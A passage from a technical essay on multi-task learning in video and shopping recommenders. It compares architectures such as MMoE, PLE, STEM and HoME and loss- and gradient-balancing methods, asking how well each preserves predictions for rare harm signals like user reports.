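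Two measures of watching can conflict. If a valid view required 10 seconds, a user who left a ten-minute video after 30 seconds would register a valid view but complete only 5% of the video. The relationship between the measures also varies, because on Wi-Fi some videos start playing automatically, while elsewhere the user has to choose them. A sluice network's fixed mixture cannot adapt to that variation, whereas MMoE's gates can. When Tang and colleagues paired completion with clicks instead, both designs improved on the single-task models for both tasks, so whether a design produces a seesaw depends on the tasks it combines.

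The differences also appeared in a four-week test on the live product. Hard sharing reduced total watch time by 1.79% compared with single-task models, while MMoE raised it by 1.73%. The sluice network predicted valid views better than MMoE in the offline test but raised watch time by only 1.29%.

### When the rarer task gets worse

Valid views and completions are both common, but Tang and colleagues also tested MMoE on clicks and purchases, which are much rarer than clicks. They used Ali-CCP, a public dataset of 84 million samples from the shopping site Taobao. Compared with single-task models, MMoE raised the AUC for clicks by only 0.0006 and lowered the AUC for purchases by 0.0302, from 0.6040 to 0.5738. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so joint training removed nearly 30% of the single-task model's advantage over guessing.

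Su and colleagues found a milder version in public data from TikTok, where users finished 28% of videos and liked 1.6%. MMoE improved the finish predictions by 0.0006 and worsened the like predictions by 0.0040. Joint training worsened the like predictions where single-task models predicted that the two outcomes would be more evenly matched, but improved them where those models predicted that one outcome would be much more prominent than the other.

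Su and colleagues propose that the problem lies in the embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent each user and video. If all tasks share one embedding, the network can store only one kind of preference, even though people finish many videos that they would never like. To test this, they selected user-video pairs that were close together in a model trained only on finishes but far apart in one trained only on likes. These pairs made up 9.6% of the samples. A joint model's shared embedding placed most of them close together, so it had followed finishes, the more common outcome. The same could plausibly happen to someone who watches upsetting videos to the end but wishes the app would stop showing them.

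A third dataset, a 1,000-user version of KuaiRand, has eight tasks with very different positive rates. With hard sharing, the AUC of the two most common tasks changed by less than 0.001, but all four tasks with positive rates below 0.3% got worse, by between 0.006 and 0.100. The largest drop, from 0.882 to 0.782, was on a task with a positive rate of 0.10%. The test set had only about 420 positive examples for that task, so small differences mean little, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. MMoE reversed the drop, reaching 0.891, and slightly improved the rarest task, but two other rare tasks still did worse than when trained alone.

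Rare tasks can also gain from joint training. *OneRank* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 26.6 billion impressions from the shopping platform Shopee, of which 40 million, or 0.15%, led to an order. With a conventional network, MMoE raised the AUC by 0.0044 for clicks, 0.0053 for adding an item to the cart, and 0.0057 for orders, the rarest of the three.

It is unclear why joint training hurt purchase prediction on Taobao but helped it on Shopee. On both sites a purchase normally follows a click, so the relationship between the tasks should be similar. The amount of data is a more promising explanation, since Shopee's 40 million orders are nearly half as many as all the samples in Ali-CCP. A positive rate of 0.15% is low, but 40 million positive examples may be enough for a task to influence the shared layers. If so, the number of positive examples matters as well as the rate.

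### Conflict or poor generalisation

*Small Towers Make Big Differences* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows why making the network bigger only partly solves the problem. The paper points out that if each task has enough parameters of its own, training can drive every loss to zero, as in the example with m. But a large tower may do this by memorising its training examples, and a recommender needs good predictions for viewers and videos it has not seen together.

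The team at Google tested this on artificial data. The two tasks were each to predict the sum of a set of sine waves, and the two sets had only a few frequencies in common. The network had two shared layers, and the researchers varied the task towers from zero to nine layers. As the towers grew, the best combinations of test errors on the two tasks first improved and then got worse. Making the shared layers larger, or the whole network wider, had much the same effect.

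At first, extra capacity reduced the conflict between the tasks. Beyond a certain point, according to the researchers, the towers could do so much by themselves that training put less pressure on the shared layers to learn anything useful to both tasks. This matters most for a task with few examples, because it has the most to gain from what the model learns on other tasks.

To fix this, the team attached a second, much smaller tower to each task during training and discarded it afterwards. A small tower can predict well only if the shared layers have already extracted useful patterns, so its errors train those layers to do so. The team tested this on a million film ratings from MovieLens, with one task predicting whether a person had watched a film and the other predicting their rating. The best version improved both predictions without making the network larger in use.

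Inaccurate predictions of reports can have two causes. If the model predicts reports badly even on the videos it trained on, conflict with other tasks is a likely cause, and more private capacity may help. If it does well on those videos but badly on new ones, it has probably memorised the few reported examples, and more private capacity could make its predictions worse.

### From purchases to reports

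The recommender tasks named in these experiments concern engagement, ratings or sales. No known experiment compares joint and single-task training on a report, block or survey task, so applying the findings to harm is an inference. One of the rare tasks in KuaiRand may be predicting the flags that De Toni and colleagues counted, but Su and colleagues identify their eight tasks only by letter.

The part of the inference that rests on rarity is fairly strong, because answers to Kuaishou's satisfaction survey are rarer than any of the outcomes whose predictions got worse under hard sharing in KuaiRand. Platforms also train such signals jointly with others. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023) describes a recommender trained on several kinds of feedback under one weighted loss, and it suggests giving negative feedback a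 negative weight in ranking.

It is less clear whether harm and engagement tasks need conflicting information. Watch time in KuaiRand hardly distinguishes flagged videos from others, so completion labels probably contain little information about flags. The tasks would then be more unrelated than opposed, like hardness and resistivity in Kang's alloys, where the larger task still hurt performance. But some features of a video, such as its topic and creator, should help predict both views and reports, so sharing may still help the report task.

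TikTok avoids much of the problem by training a separate model on survey answers. Yu and colleagues' model has one output for each type of complaint. These outputs share layers with one another but not with tasks such as likes and follows. TikTok then adds the model's predictions to the ranking score. When it launched the model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The published results compare the new model with having no survey model at all, so they show that a separately trained harm model can be useful, but not that a jointly trained one would have done worse.

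A platform could answer the question for its own system fairly easily by training a second model only on reports from the same logs and comparing it with the joint model on later data. If the separate model did better, joint training would be the problem. If both did badly, the more likely problem would be too few usable reports, which changing the network would do little to fix.

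## Experts, gates and separate task towers

A separate model like TikTok's keeps likes and completed views from distorting its predictions, but it also can't learn from them, and the company has to run a second model. Engineers at YouTube, Tencent and Kuaishou have looked for a compromise in which the tasks share a single network but each has some parts of it to itself.

With plain shared layers, a task has only its tower. If x is the data about the viewer and the video, f the shared layers and hₖ the tower of task k, the prediction is:

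yₖ = hₖ(f(x))

Every tower receives the same f(x), so none of them can recover what f has left out.

### Shared experts, separate gates

In MMoE, each task's gate mixes the outputs of n shared experts, f₁ to fₙ:

yₖ = hₖ(gₖ₁(x)f₁(x) + … + gₖₙ(x)fₙ(x))

The gate's weights, gₖ₁ to gₖₙ, are all positive, depend on x and add up to 1.

The report task now has a tower and a gate, but it still has no expert of its own. Training updates each expert with every task's gradient, multiplied by the weight that the task's gate gives that expert. Suppose the gate for reports gives one expert a weight of 0.9, while the gate for completed views gives it only 0.05. In the earlier comparison, the gradient for an outcome with a 20% positive rate was typically 40 times as large as for one with a 0.01% rate. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the relative size of their contributions to this expert's update is 0.05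 × 40 = 2 for completed views and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for reports. The expert therefore learns mainly from completed views, even though the report task depends on it almost entirely.

*Modeling Task Relationships in Multi-task Learning with Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) introduced MMoE and compared it on artificial data with two simpler networks, one with plain shared layers and one with experts but a single gate for both tasks. The team varied how closely the two tasks were related and trained each network 200 times per setting. When the tasks were identical, the one-gate network did as well as MMoE. As the tasks became less alike, the one-gate network got clearly worse, while MMoE hardly changed.

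However, the best runs of all three networks were about equally good. Plain shared layers could learn both tasks, but training often got stuck on a poor solution. MMoE's advantage on these small problems was largely that it trained more reliably.

Ma and colleagues also ran two live tests on a large Google content recommendation system. In one, a shared-layer model with a second task for satisfaction, a category that included likes, raised satisfaction by 19.72% and lowered engagement by 0.22% compared with a model trained only on engagement. In the other, replacing the top shared layer with MMoE raised satisfaction by a further 2.65% and engagement by 0.25%.

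Adding the satisfaction task thus raised satisfaction about seven times as much as improving the network did, and MMoE roughly recovered the lost engagement. A like is a form of engagement, so this is only weak evidence about wellbeing. It does suggest that whether a company predicts an outcome at all can matter much more than the design of its network. The team considered its offline accuracy results for the satisfaction task too noisy to publish because the labels were so sparse.

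### YouTube's ranking system in 2019

The YouTube system that Kumthekar and colleagues described in 2019 is the closest published case to a wellbeing task in a jointly trained industrial network. It ranked a few hundred candidates for the list of videos to watch next. Its tasks included engagement measures, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction measures, such as likes, dismissals and viewers' ratings of recommendations. Ratings are close to a wellbeing objective because they record viewers' own judgements, and a dismissal resembles a tap on "Not Interested". All these tasks shared one MMoE layer.

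YouTube tested the design live, measuring engagement by time spent on recommended videos and satisfaction by ratings in user surveys. The table compares three networks against a shared-layer network that needed 3.7 million multiplications per prediction, a rough measure of computation.

| Network | Multiplications | Time spent | Survey ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger shared layers | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
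| MMoE, 4 experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| MMoE, 8 experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

All three networks improved both measures, so YouTube did not have to trade one measure for the other here. At the larger size, MMoE raised survey ratings by about 1.2 percentage points more than shared layers did. But enlarging the shared layers raised ratings more than switching to MMoE at the original size did, so the original network was probably too small to serve both groups of tasks well.

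The live results depend on both the predictions and the ranking weights, which engineers tuned by hand. Kumthekar and colleagues published no accuracy figures for individual tasks, so nobody outside YouTube can tell whether the network predicted dismissals better than a separate model would have.

The gates partly separated the tasks. Satisfaction tasks relied heavily on a small set of experts, while several engagement tasks shared experts with one another. But every task also used a hidden layer beneath the experts, so the satisfaction tasks still depended on what that layer preserved. YouTube kept the layer because experts that read the much larger raw input would have required too much computation.

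Gates can also collapse onto very few experts. An expert with a slightly larger weight receives larger gradients and improves faster, so the gate gives it still more weight, until most other experts have weights near zero. When YouTube trained its models on many machines at once, there was a 20% chance of a collapse. Predictions for tasks with collapsed gates became less accurate. The engineers fixed this by setting each expert's weight to zero with a probability of 10% during training and rescaling the rest, which kept a gate from relying on a single expert.

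Other kinds of instability remained. Gilmer, Wei and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* that larger and more complex models are more likely to have a loss that grows during training instead of shrinking.

### Experts that belong to one task

In principle, MMoE can reserve an expert for reports if training sets that expert's weight to zero in every other gate. At Tencent, Hongyan Tang and colleagues trained an MMoE network with three experts to predict valid views and completion, then recorded the gate weights on the test data. Each expert got nearly the same weight from both gates, and neither gate gave any expert a weight of zero.

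The two gates did not produce two specialised sets of experts. One reason may be that valid views and completion both measure watching. At YouTube, where the tasks differed more, the gates also differed more. But nothing in the training loss directly rewards gates for different tasks for using different experts.

The Tencent team therefore built the separation into the network. In customised gate control (CGC), each task has experts of its own alongside the shared ones:

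yₖ = hₖ(Σᵢ aₖᵢ(x)eₖᵢ(x) + Σⱼ bₖⱼ(x)sⱼ(x))

Here eₖ₁, eₖ₂ and so on are the experts reserved for task k, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the shared experts. The gate's weights, a and b, together add up to 1. No other tower is connected to task k's experts, so no other task's gradients can change them. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.05, gradients from the completed-view task would no longer change the expert that the report task uses.

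PLE stacks two or more such levels, and only the reserved experts on the top level are trained solely by their own task. Each lower level has an additional gate that mixes all the experts on that level, including the reserved ones, and passes the result to the shared experts above. During training, gradients flow back along the same path, so an error in predicting completion can pass from the completion tower through an upper shared expert to a lower expert reserved for reports. The Tencent team chose this arrangement because it is often unclear, early in a network, which patterns will be useful to one task and which to several.

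The table gives each design's gains over single-task models. A positive number for completion means a smaller error. The last two columns come from a four-week live test.

| Design | Valid views (AUC) | Completion | Views per user | Watch time per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMoE | +0.0016 | +0.0001 | +1.94% | +1.73% |
| MMoE, two levels | +0.0028 | −0.0009 | +1.96% | +1.10% |
| CGC | +0.0045 | about 0 | +3.92% | +2.75% |
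| PLE | +0.0044 | +0.0013 | +4.17% | +3.57% |

CGC alone achieves the whole improvement in predicting valid views, and PLE's extra level also improves predictions of completion. Depth alone does not explain this, because adding a second level to MMoE improved its predictions of valid views but worsened those of completion.

Reserved experts also helped some rarer outcomes. PLE trained on four tasks beat single-task models on all four, by 0.0058 for shares and 0.0080 for comments. On the Taobao data, where MMoE had made purchase predictions much worse, PLE raised their AUC by 0.0057 over the single-task model.

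PLE has performed less well in other teams' tests. In the TikTok data that Su and colleagues used, PLE predicted likes no better than MMoE (AUC 0.9016 against 0.9018), so the reserved experts recovered none of the accuracy lost in joint training. At Shopee, Jiakai Tang and colleagues found that PLE predicted orders slightly less well than MMoE when both used a conventional network (0.8872 against 0.8881). Reserved experts can protect a rare task, but the evidence is too mixed for a company to assume that they will.

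Tencent measured success entirely by engagement. The PLE paper calls views and watch time per user the system's ultimate goal, and none of its recommendation tasks concerns harm or dislike. If the new network had become better at finding videos that people watch and later regret, that would have counted as an improvement in the live test.

### Embeddings that belong to one task

Reserved experts may have failed on TikTok because all the experts used the same embeddings, which mostly reflected the more common outcome. Su and colleagues' proposed design, STEM, gives each task its own embedding table in addition to a shared one. A user who finishes upsetting videos could then be close to them in the table for completed views and far from them in the table for reports.

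Each task also has its own experts, which read only that task's embeddings. The tower of task k then receives a mixture of three things:

input to tower k = Σ a · (own experts) + Σ b · (shared experts) + Σ c · SG(other tasks' experts)

The a, b and c are gate weights. SG stands for stop-gradient, which leaves a value unchanged during prediction but treats it as a constant when training computes gradients. The report tower can therefore use what the experts for completed views have learned without its errors altering them, and the tower for completed views can use the report experts in the same way.

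On the TikTok data, STEM raised the AUC for likes to 0.9095, above the single-task model's 0.9058, and slightly improved the prediction of finished videos. Without gradient blocking, the AUC for likes fell to 0.9008, lower than MMoE's. Su and colleagues also tried PLE with separate embedding tables, which exactly matched the single-task model. Separate tables were therefore enough to stop the harm from joint training, but the like task improved only when it could also use the output of the other task's experts directly, without its gradients updating them.

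The results on KuaiRand are more mixed. STEM beat single-task models on three of the four tasks with positive rates below 0.3%, though the test set had only a few hundred positive examples for some of these tasks. Its AUC on the two most common tasks fell by 0.0011 and 0.0013. A company that judges its network mainly by those common tasks might reject a design that predicts rare outcomes better.

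Model size is another obstacle, but it can be reduced. Embedding tables hold a large share of a recommender's parameters, and the full design needed 2.85 times as many parameters on the TikTok data. Giving each task separate tables only for user features lowered this to 1.23 times as many, while the average AUC of the two tasks fell only from 0.8304 to 0.8301. Tencent has used the design in its advertising system, where the value of sales rose by 3.9% to 7.1% in three live tests.

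### When a task hardly uses its own experts

After adopting MMoE successfully, Kuaishou spent years trying to improve on it with more experts, more levels and reserved experts, but none of these helped. In the paper on HoME, Xu Wang and colleagues trace the failures to expert collapse, expert degradation and expert underfitting. They measure accuracy by computing an AUC for each user and averaging the results, and they regard a change of 0.0003 to 0.0005 as commercially significant.

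Expert collapse at Kuaishou resembled what YouTube had seen. In most cases, the gates gave one of six experts a weight above 0.98. That expert's average output was about 100 times smaller than the others', so the gates could not weigh the experts fairly. Some experts also produced zeros more than 90% of the time, so they had little gradient to learn from. Kuaishou put the experts' outputs on a common scale and replaced the function that produced the zeros. AUC on the eight tasks compared rose by 0.0011 to 0.0024.

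After that repair, the company could use CGC, but expert degradation appeared. Two experts that all tasks were supposed to share each served one task almost exclusively. When the engineers removed the shared experts and the gates, no task's AUC fell by more than 0.0006. Expert degradation could weaken predictions for a harm task, which benefits from the labels of common tasks mainly through shared experts.

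HoME addresses degradation by sorting the tasks into two groups. One covers watching, such as viewing a video for a long time, and the other covers active responses, such as liking or commenting. The first level of the network has experts for each group and experts shared by all tasks. The second level adds experts for individual tasks. The grouping raised AUC by between 0.0016 and 0.0029 without adding parameters, and the comment task gained the most.

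Under Kuaishou's division, a report task would presumably go with likes, comments and follows, because a report is also an active response. But those other actions signal interest, so the group's experts would learn mostly from people who wanted to see more. A third group for reports, dismissals and "Not Interested" taps might suit these tasks better, though its experts would have fewer labels to learn from.

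Expert underfitting affects tasks with sparse labels most directly. These tasks had their own experts, but their gates put most of the weight on shared experts, which had learned from common tasks. A task's own expert receives gradients only from that task, scaled by the weight the gate gives it. If it starts out less useful than a shared expert, the gate gives it less weight, its gradients shrink and it becomes even less likely to catch up.

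Kuaishou's remedy adds two kinds of gate. A self-gate adds a second path from a branch's own experts to the next level, so gradients can reach them even when the main gate gives them little weight. A feature gate gives each expert its own version of the input, with each feature multiplied by a number between 0 and 2. Experts can then emphasise different features without competing over a single version.

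The self-gates are the part of HoME that most directly helps gradients reach neglected experts, but they had the smallest measured effect. They raised the AUC by 0.0001 to 0.0006, and by no more than 0.0002 for likes, comments, saves, forwards and follows. The feature gates raised it by 0.0008 to 0.0018, but they also increased the number of parameters from about 205 million to 292 million, so some of their benefit could come from the larger size.

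Altogether, HoME improved accuracy over the original MMoE by 0.0038 to 0.0067, with the largest gains for forwards and saves. In a live test on the main app, total play time rose by 0.64%, comments by 1.97% and forwards by 2.01%. All eight tasks in the accuracy comparison and all the live measures are forms of engagement.

A later comparison at Kuaishou found much less benefit. *SMES* includes both HoME and MMoE among its baselines, and HoME's AUC was 0.0002 lower than MMoE's for likes and 0.0019 lower for long views. It was noticeably higher only for effective views, by 0.0013. The newer MMoE baseline may already have had the repair for collapsed experts, but that would explain only part of the difference between the two comparisons. Gains of this kind evidently depend a good deal on how well a company has tuned the design it is replacing.

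### A large pool of experts

*SMES* reports that a bigger network does not help every task. On KuaiRand, adding parameters steadily improved predictions of effective views but sometimes worsened predictions of likes and follows, which have far fewer positive examples. Bigger networks also take longer to run. The Kuaishou team therefore designed a sparse network, in which each task uses only a few experts from a large pool for each video.

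If each task chose its experts independently, the saving could disappear. Suppose 21 tasks each select 8 of 100 experts. Together they could select all 100, and the system would have to run them all. SMES instead selects some experts for all tasks jointly, then lets each task add a few. With 6 joint experts and 2 more for each task, the system runs at most 6 + 21 × 2 = 48 experts.

SMES selects the joint experts by adding up the weights that all the tasks' gates assign to each expert and taking the experts with the highest totals. By default, every task counts equally. Kuaishou's own dataset has 21 tasks, so a single report task would contribute about 5% of the total, and engagement tasks would mostly determine the joint experts. Engineers can instead give a task more weight in the sum.

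The experts added for one task can also be selected for any other task and updated by it. SMES therefore guarantees the report task some choice of experts on each video, which is weaker protection than CGC's private experts. The SMES training loss also penalizes concentrating use on a few experts, to prevent the kind of collapse that YouTube and Kuaishou had encountered.

Removing the individual choices lowered the per-user AUC for likes from 0.6284 to 0.6010 on KuaiRand and from 0.8492 to 0.8481 on Kuaishou's data. Removing the joint experts lowered it by a similar amount, so accurate prediction of likes depended on both.

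Kuaishou tested SMES live against HoME in the last week of October 2025. Watch time rose by 0.31%, likes by 0.64%, follows by 1.56% and comments by 2.45%. SMES also responded in half the time of a comparable network that runs all its experts. This could indirectly help a minority objective, since serving each additional task takes less computation.

### Reading without overwriting

The designs above divide the tasks after earlier layers have produced a common description of the viewer and the video. OneRank, which Shopee tested in 2026, divides them from the input onward. It uses a Transformer, the type of network behind language models. A Transformer processes its input as a sequence of units called tokens, and a mechanism called attention lets each token draw information from others. OneRank's sequence contains the products a user has interacted with, followed by the candidates for ranking.

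OneRank places one token for each task (click, add to cart and order) beside each candidate. Each token can draw on the user's history and the candidate, but not on the other tasks' tokens. Each task can therefore collect different information from the first layer onwards. For instance, an order token might draw mostly on past purchases, and a click token on recent browsing.

Near the end of the network, each task can use the other tasks' results. OneRank blocks the gradients here, as STEM does, so that an error in predicting orders cannot change the click task's result. Engineers can also restrict which results each task uses. In a shop, they might let the order task use the click and add-to-cart results, but not the other way round. On a video platform, a report task could use the completion task's results with the same one-way restriction.

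The isolation is incomplete because all the tokens pass through the same Transformer layers. Gradients from clicks, cart additions and orders still update the same parameters in those layers, and clicks are 26 times as common as orders in Shopee's data. Only the tokens and some of the later components are specific to one task.

Compared with PLE on top of another strong Transformer, OneRank raised the AUC for clicks from 0.7770 to 0.7910, for additions to the cart from 0.8371 to 0.8463 and for orders from 0.8996 to 0.9024. Orders, the rarest task, gained the least. When Jiakai Tang and colleagues removed the task tokens, the AUC for additions to the cart fell by 0.0039, but it fell by only 0.0003 when they removed gradient blocking.

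Blocking gradients was decisive in STEM but made almost no difference in OneRank, probably because the two networks apply it at different points. In STEM, it stops other tasks from updating a task's own experts and embeddings, and removing it turns those private embeddings back into shared ones. In OneRank, the block comes late, after the tasks have already influenced one another through the common layers. Shopee's 40 million orders may also have made the order task less vulnerable to interference. It is therefore hard to judge the effect of gradient blocking in a system without knowing which parameters it protects.

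In a seven-day live test, the value of sales per user rose by 1.01% and advertising revenue per user by 0.81%. Shopee's only measure of user experience, the rate of "bad queries", fell by 2.29%. That is an improvement in relevance for shoppers, but it is little evidence about content that could harm them.

### What reserved capacity guarantees

If a task has truly private parameters, no other task's errors can change them. For a harm objective, this removes the danger that training on billions of views erases a pattern that matters only for predicting reports. The results for purchases on Taobao and likes on TikTok show that the right design can preserve such patterns for rare outcomes, though neither outcome is a harm.

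The guarantee prevents interference but doesn't ensure accuracy, because a private expert still has to learn from its own task's labels. The number of labels depends heavily on the platform's size. Kuaishou records about 50 billion interactions a day, and its satisfaction survey gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. If each interaction were a single view, the survey could yield up to 5 million answers a day. A platform with a thousandth of the traffic would get at most 5,000. The same private expert might learn well on the larger platform but memorise a handful of examples or go unused on the smaller one.

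More labels would not help if they didn't capture the harm. If most people who see the spice video believe it and don't report it, even a well-protected report task will correctly predict few reports.

Reserved capacity also doesn't set a prediction's weight in the ranking. Tencent's engineers chose the ranking weights for PLE's predictions through live experiments, looking for the values that most improved the product's metrics, chiefly views and watch time. They would have chosen the weight for a prediction of user reports the same way.

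## Loss weights and gradient corrections

Reserved experts protect part of a network, but even PLE and OneRank have some layers that every task updates. Engineers can change how much each task affects those layers without changing the architecture, either by adjusting the loss weights or by altering the gradients before updating the parameters. Both methods change the model's predictions but not the ranking weights.

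### Fixed weights and schedules

The simplest method gives each task a fixed training weight. This weight affects the shared parameters much more than the task's own tower. Most large networks train with an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so multiplying all of a tower's gradients by ten barely changes how fast the tower learns.

Finding good weights takes a lot of computation because each attempt requires retraining the network. With five tasks, only the four ratios between weights matter, but trying five values for each ratio would take 625 training runs. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues trained 54 networks to map the trade-off between just two tasks, one for each combination of nine weightings and six learning rates.

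The way a team averages a loss can also act as a weight, even if no explicit weight changes. At Tencent, a user can comment on an item only after clicking it, so Hongyan Tang and colleagues average each task's loss only over the examples where that outcome was possible. If Kuaishou similarly averaged its satisfaction survey's loss over answers alone instead of all views, each answer would count at least 10,000 times as much, because the survey gets less than one answer per 10,000 views.

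The Tencent team also noticed that a task's importance seemed to vary during training, so it gave PLE a schedule:

weight after t rounds = starting weight × γᵗ

After ten rounds of training, the weight is 2.6 times its starting value if γ is 1.1, and about a third of it if γ is 0.9. Engineers choose the starting weight and γ in advance, so they can favour reports late in training, but the schedule does not adjust if the report predictions get worse. The PLE paper does not compare results with and without the schedule.

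### Weights that adjust during training

In uncertainty weighting, the network learns the weights along with its other parameters. The method comes from *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017). Each task gets an extra parameter, σ, that represents how noisy its outcome is. In the usual form, a task with loss L then contributes this to the total:

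L / (2σ²) + log σ

Raising σ shrinks the first term, while the second term keeps σ from growing without limit. For a given L, the sum is smallest when σ² = L, so the task's weight settles at 1/(2L) and tasks with lower losses get higher weights.

This rule favors rare outcomes, partly by accident. If a network has learned only how common each outcome is, its average loss is about 0.50 for an outcome with a 20% positive rate and about 0.001 for one with a 0.01% rate, because "no" is nearly always the right answer for the rare outcome. The rare task therefore gets about 490 times the weight, even though the network can't yet distinguish videos that people report from other videos. Since the rare task's gradients are typically 40 times smaller, its weighted gradients would be about 12 times as large as the common task's.

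Label noise, by contrast, lowers a task's weight. If two outcomes are equally rare, the one with less predictable labels keeps a higher loss and so gets a lower weight. A campaign of false reports could therefore reduce the report task's influence.

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, found that uncertainty weighting tended to raise the weights too far and too fast as losses fell, after which training deteriorated. Their own method, GradNorm, keeps the sum of the weights constant and controls the size of each task's gradient directly:

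target size for task k = average gradient size × rₖᵅ

GradNorm computes rₖ by dividing the task's current loss by its initial loss, then dividing that ratio by its average across tasks. A high rₖ means the task is learning slowly. The method then adjusts the training weights to bring the gradients closer to their target sizes. Suppose the loss for completed views has fallen to 50% of its initial value and the loss for reports to 90%. With α = 1.5, the target gradient for reports is (0.9/0.5)^1.5 ≈ 2.4 times the target for completed views. With α = 0, the targets are equal.

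Whether this helps a lagging minority task depends on the starting loss from which GradNorm measures progress. When the initial loss depends heavily on how the network is initialized, Chen and colleagues suggest using a theoretical value instead. For a yes-or-no task this is 0.69, the loss from predicting 50% every time. A report tower can get from there to 0.001 just by learning that reports are rare. GradNorm would count this drop as very large progress and, in the example with positive rates of 20% and 0.01%, set the rare task's target gradient at about one ten-thousandth of the common task's. Engineers could avoid the problem by measuring progress from the loss of a model that always predicts each task's average rate, or by setting α to 0.

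Chen and colleagues tested GradNorm on photographs of rooms, with a network that estimated depth, identified objects and worked out which way surfaces faced. GradNorm beat equal weights on all three tasks, reducing the depth error from 0.944 to 0.925 metres. But fixed weights derived from a GradNorm run did about as well, and slightly better on two of the three tasks. Apparently, much of the benefit came from finding good weights, and changing them during training added little.

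### One step with conflicting gradients

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) and gradient projection (PCGrad) work on the gradients themselves. Suppose two shared parameters have these gradients for an engagement task and a harm task:

g_E = (4, 0) and g_H = (−1, 1)

The dot product of the two gradients, g_E·g_H, is −4. Because it is negative, the gradients conflict. Ordinary training with equal weights steps against their sum, d = (3, 1). If the step is small enough that the gradients hardly change, each loss falls by about the step size times d·g, where g is that loss's gradient. With a step of 0.1, the engagement loss falls by about 1.2 and the harm loss rises by about 0.2.

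Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted MGDA, which dates from 2012, to neural networks. It looks for the shortest possible mixture of the gradients:

d = a·g_E + (1 − a)·g_H

For two tasks, the best a has a simple formula, with the result limited to between 0 and 1:

a = (g_H − g_E)·g_H / |g_E − g_H|²

Here that is 6/26, or 0.23, so d = (0.15, 0.77). A small step against the shortest mixture reduces every task's loss, unless that mixture is zero. In this example, both losses fall by 0.06.

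PCGrad comes from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. They argue that conflict does most damage when one gradient is much larger than the other and the losses curve sharply, because a step then helps the larger task less than expected and hurts the smaller one more. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other:

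g_E′ = g_E − (g_E·g_H / |g_H|²) g_H = (4, 0) + 2(−1, 1) = (2, 2)

g_H′ = g_H − (g_E·g_H / |g_E|²) g_E = (−1, 1) + 0.25(4, 0) = (0, 1)

Their sum is d = (2, 3). With more than two tasks, PCGrad compares each gradient with the others in random order. The table gives the first-order changes for a step of 0.1.

| Method | d | Engagement loss | Harm loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (3, 1) | −1.20 | +0.20 |
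| PCGrad | (2, 3) | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Both corrections help the harm task here and amount to reweighting the two gradients. PCGrad's direction is 1.25 times the engagement gradient plus 3 times the harm gradient. A fixed weight of 2.4 on harm would give the same direction, and any fixed weight above 2 would have stopped the harm loss from rising. The corrections differ from fixed weights only if the ratio of the two weights changes a lot during training.

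PCGrad does nothing for a rare task whose gradient is small but doesn't conflict with the others. In Kang's alloy experiment, the larger task hurt the smaller one although their gradients were on average almost at right angles, and PCGrad would have corrected little of that imbalance. MGDA gives small gradients more weight whether or not they conflict. If two gradients are at right angles and one is 40 times as large, MGDA gives the smaller one 1,600 times the weight, and both losses fall at the same rate.

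This preference can backfire when positive examples are scarce, because many batches then contain no reported video. The report gradient in such a batch is tiny and only lowers the predicted chance of a report. MGDA would still give it most of the weight, which would shrink the whole step. Some versions rescale the gradients first, which avoids the tiny steps but can amplify noise. The guarantee that no task gets worse also requires the true gradients, as *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) points out, and a batch gives only an estimate of them.

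These methods also take longer to run, since they usually need a separate gradient for every task. Sener and Koltun found a way to use only one pass through the shared layers, using the gradients on the layers' output. In tests by Xin and colleagues with only two tasks, computing separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. The slowdown could be larger for a ranking model with sixty tasks.

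### A method that worsens no task can stop too early

MGDA stops when no direction improves every task. That can happen at any point on the Pareto frontier, including one with very poor harm predictions.

In the earlier example, the model has one shared parameter, t, and losses of (t − 1)² for engagement and (t + 1)² for harm. If training starts at t = 0.9, MGDA stops immediately because the two gradients are opposed, leaving an engagement loss of 0.01 and a harm loss of 3.61. If it starts at −0.9, the two losses are swapped. Training with equal fixed weights would reach t = 0 from either start.

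PCGrad gets stuck in the same places, because removing the conflicting part of two exactly opposed gradients leaves no update. Tianhe Yu's team proved that, for two tasks with bowl-shaped losses, PCGrad either reaches the lowest total loss or stops where the gradients are exactly opposed. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice, because noise between batches keeps the gradients from being exact opposites. That is plausible for a network with millions of shared parameters.

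The starting point could still matter for a platform that adds a report task to a network it has trained on engagement for years. MGDA's rule against making any task worse applies equally to engagement and report predictions. While the network has spare capacity, it can improve both. Once that capacity runs out, the rule excludes any update that would make engagement predictions less accurate, however much it would improve report predictions.

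Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, raise this objection to both methods, warning that they may over-optimise one objective and overlook others. Their alternative starts from the average gradient, g₀, and searches nearby for the direction that most helps the task that would gain least:

choose d to maximise the smallest gₖ·d, with |d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|

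Setting c to 0 gives ordinary training, and a very large c gives MGDA. For any c below 1, the method moves toward a low average loss, so the result depends less on the starting point. But in an average over sixty tasks, the reports task gets only a sixtieth of the weight. The method also works with a different overall objective instead of the average, which would let a company give reports more weight, but someone would then have to choose the weights again.

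### Training for the worst-off task

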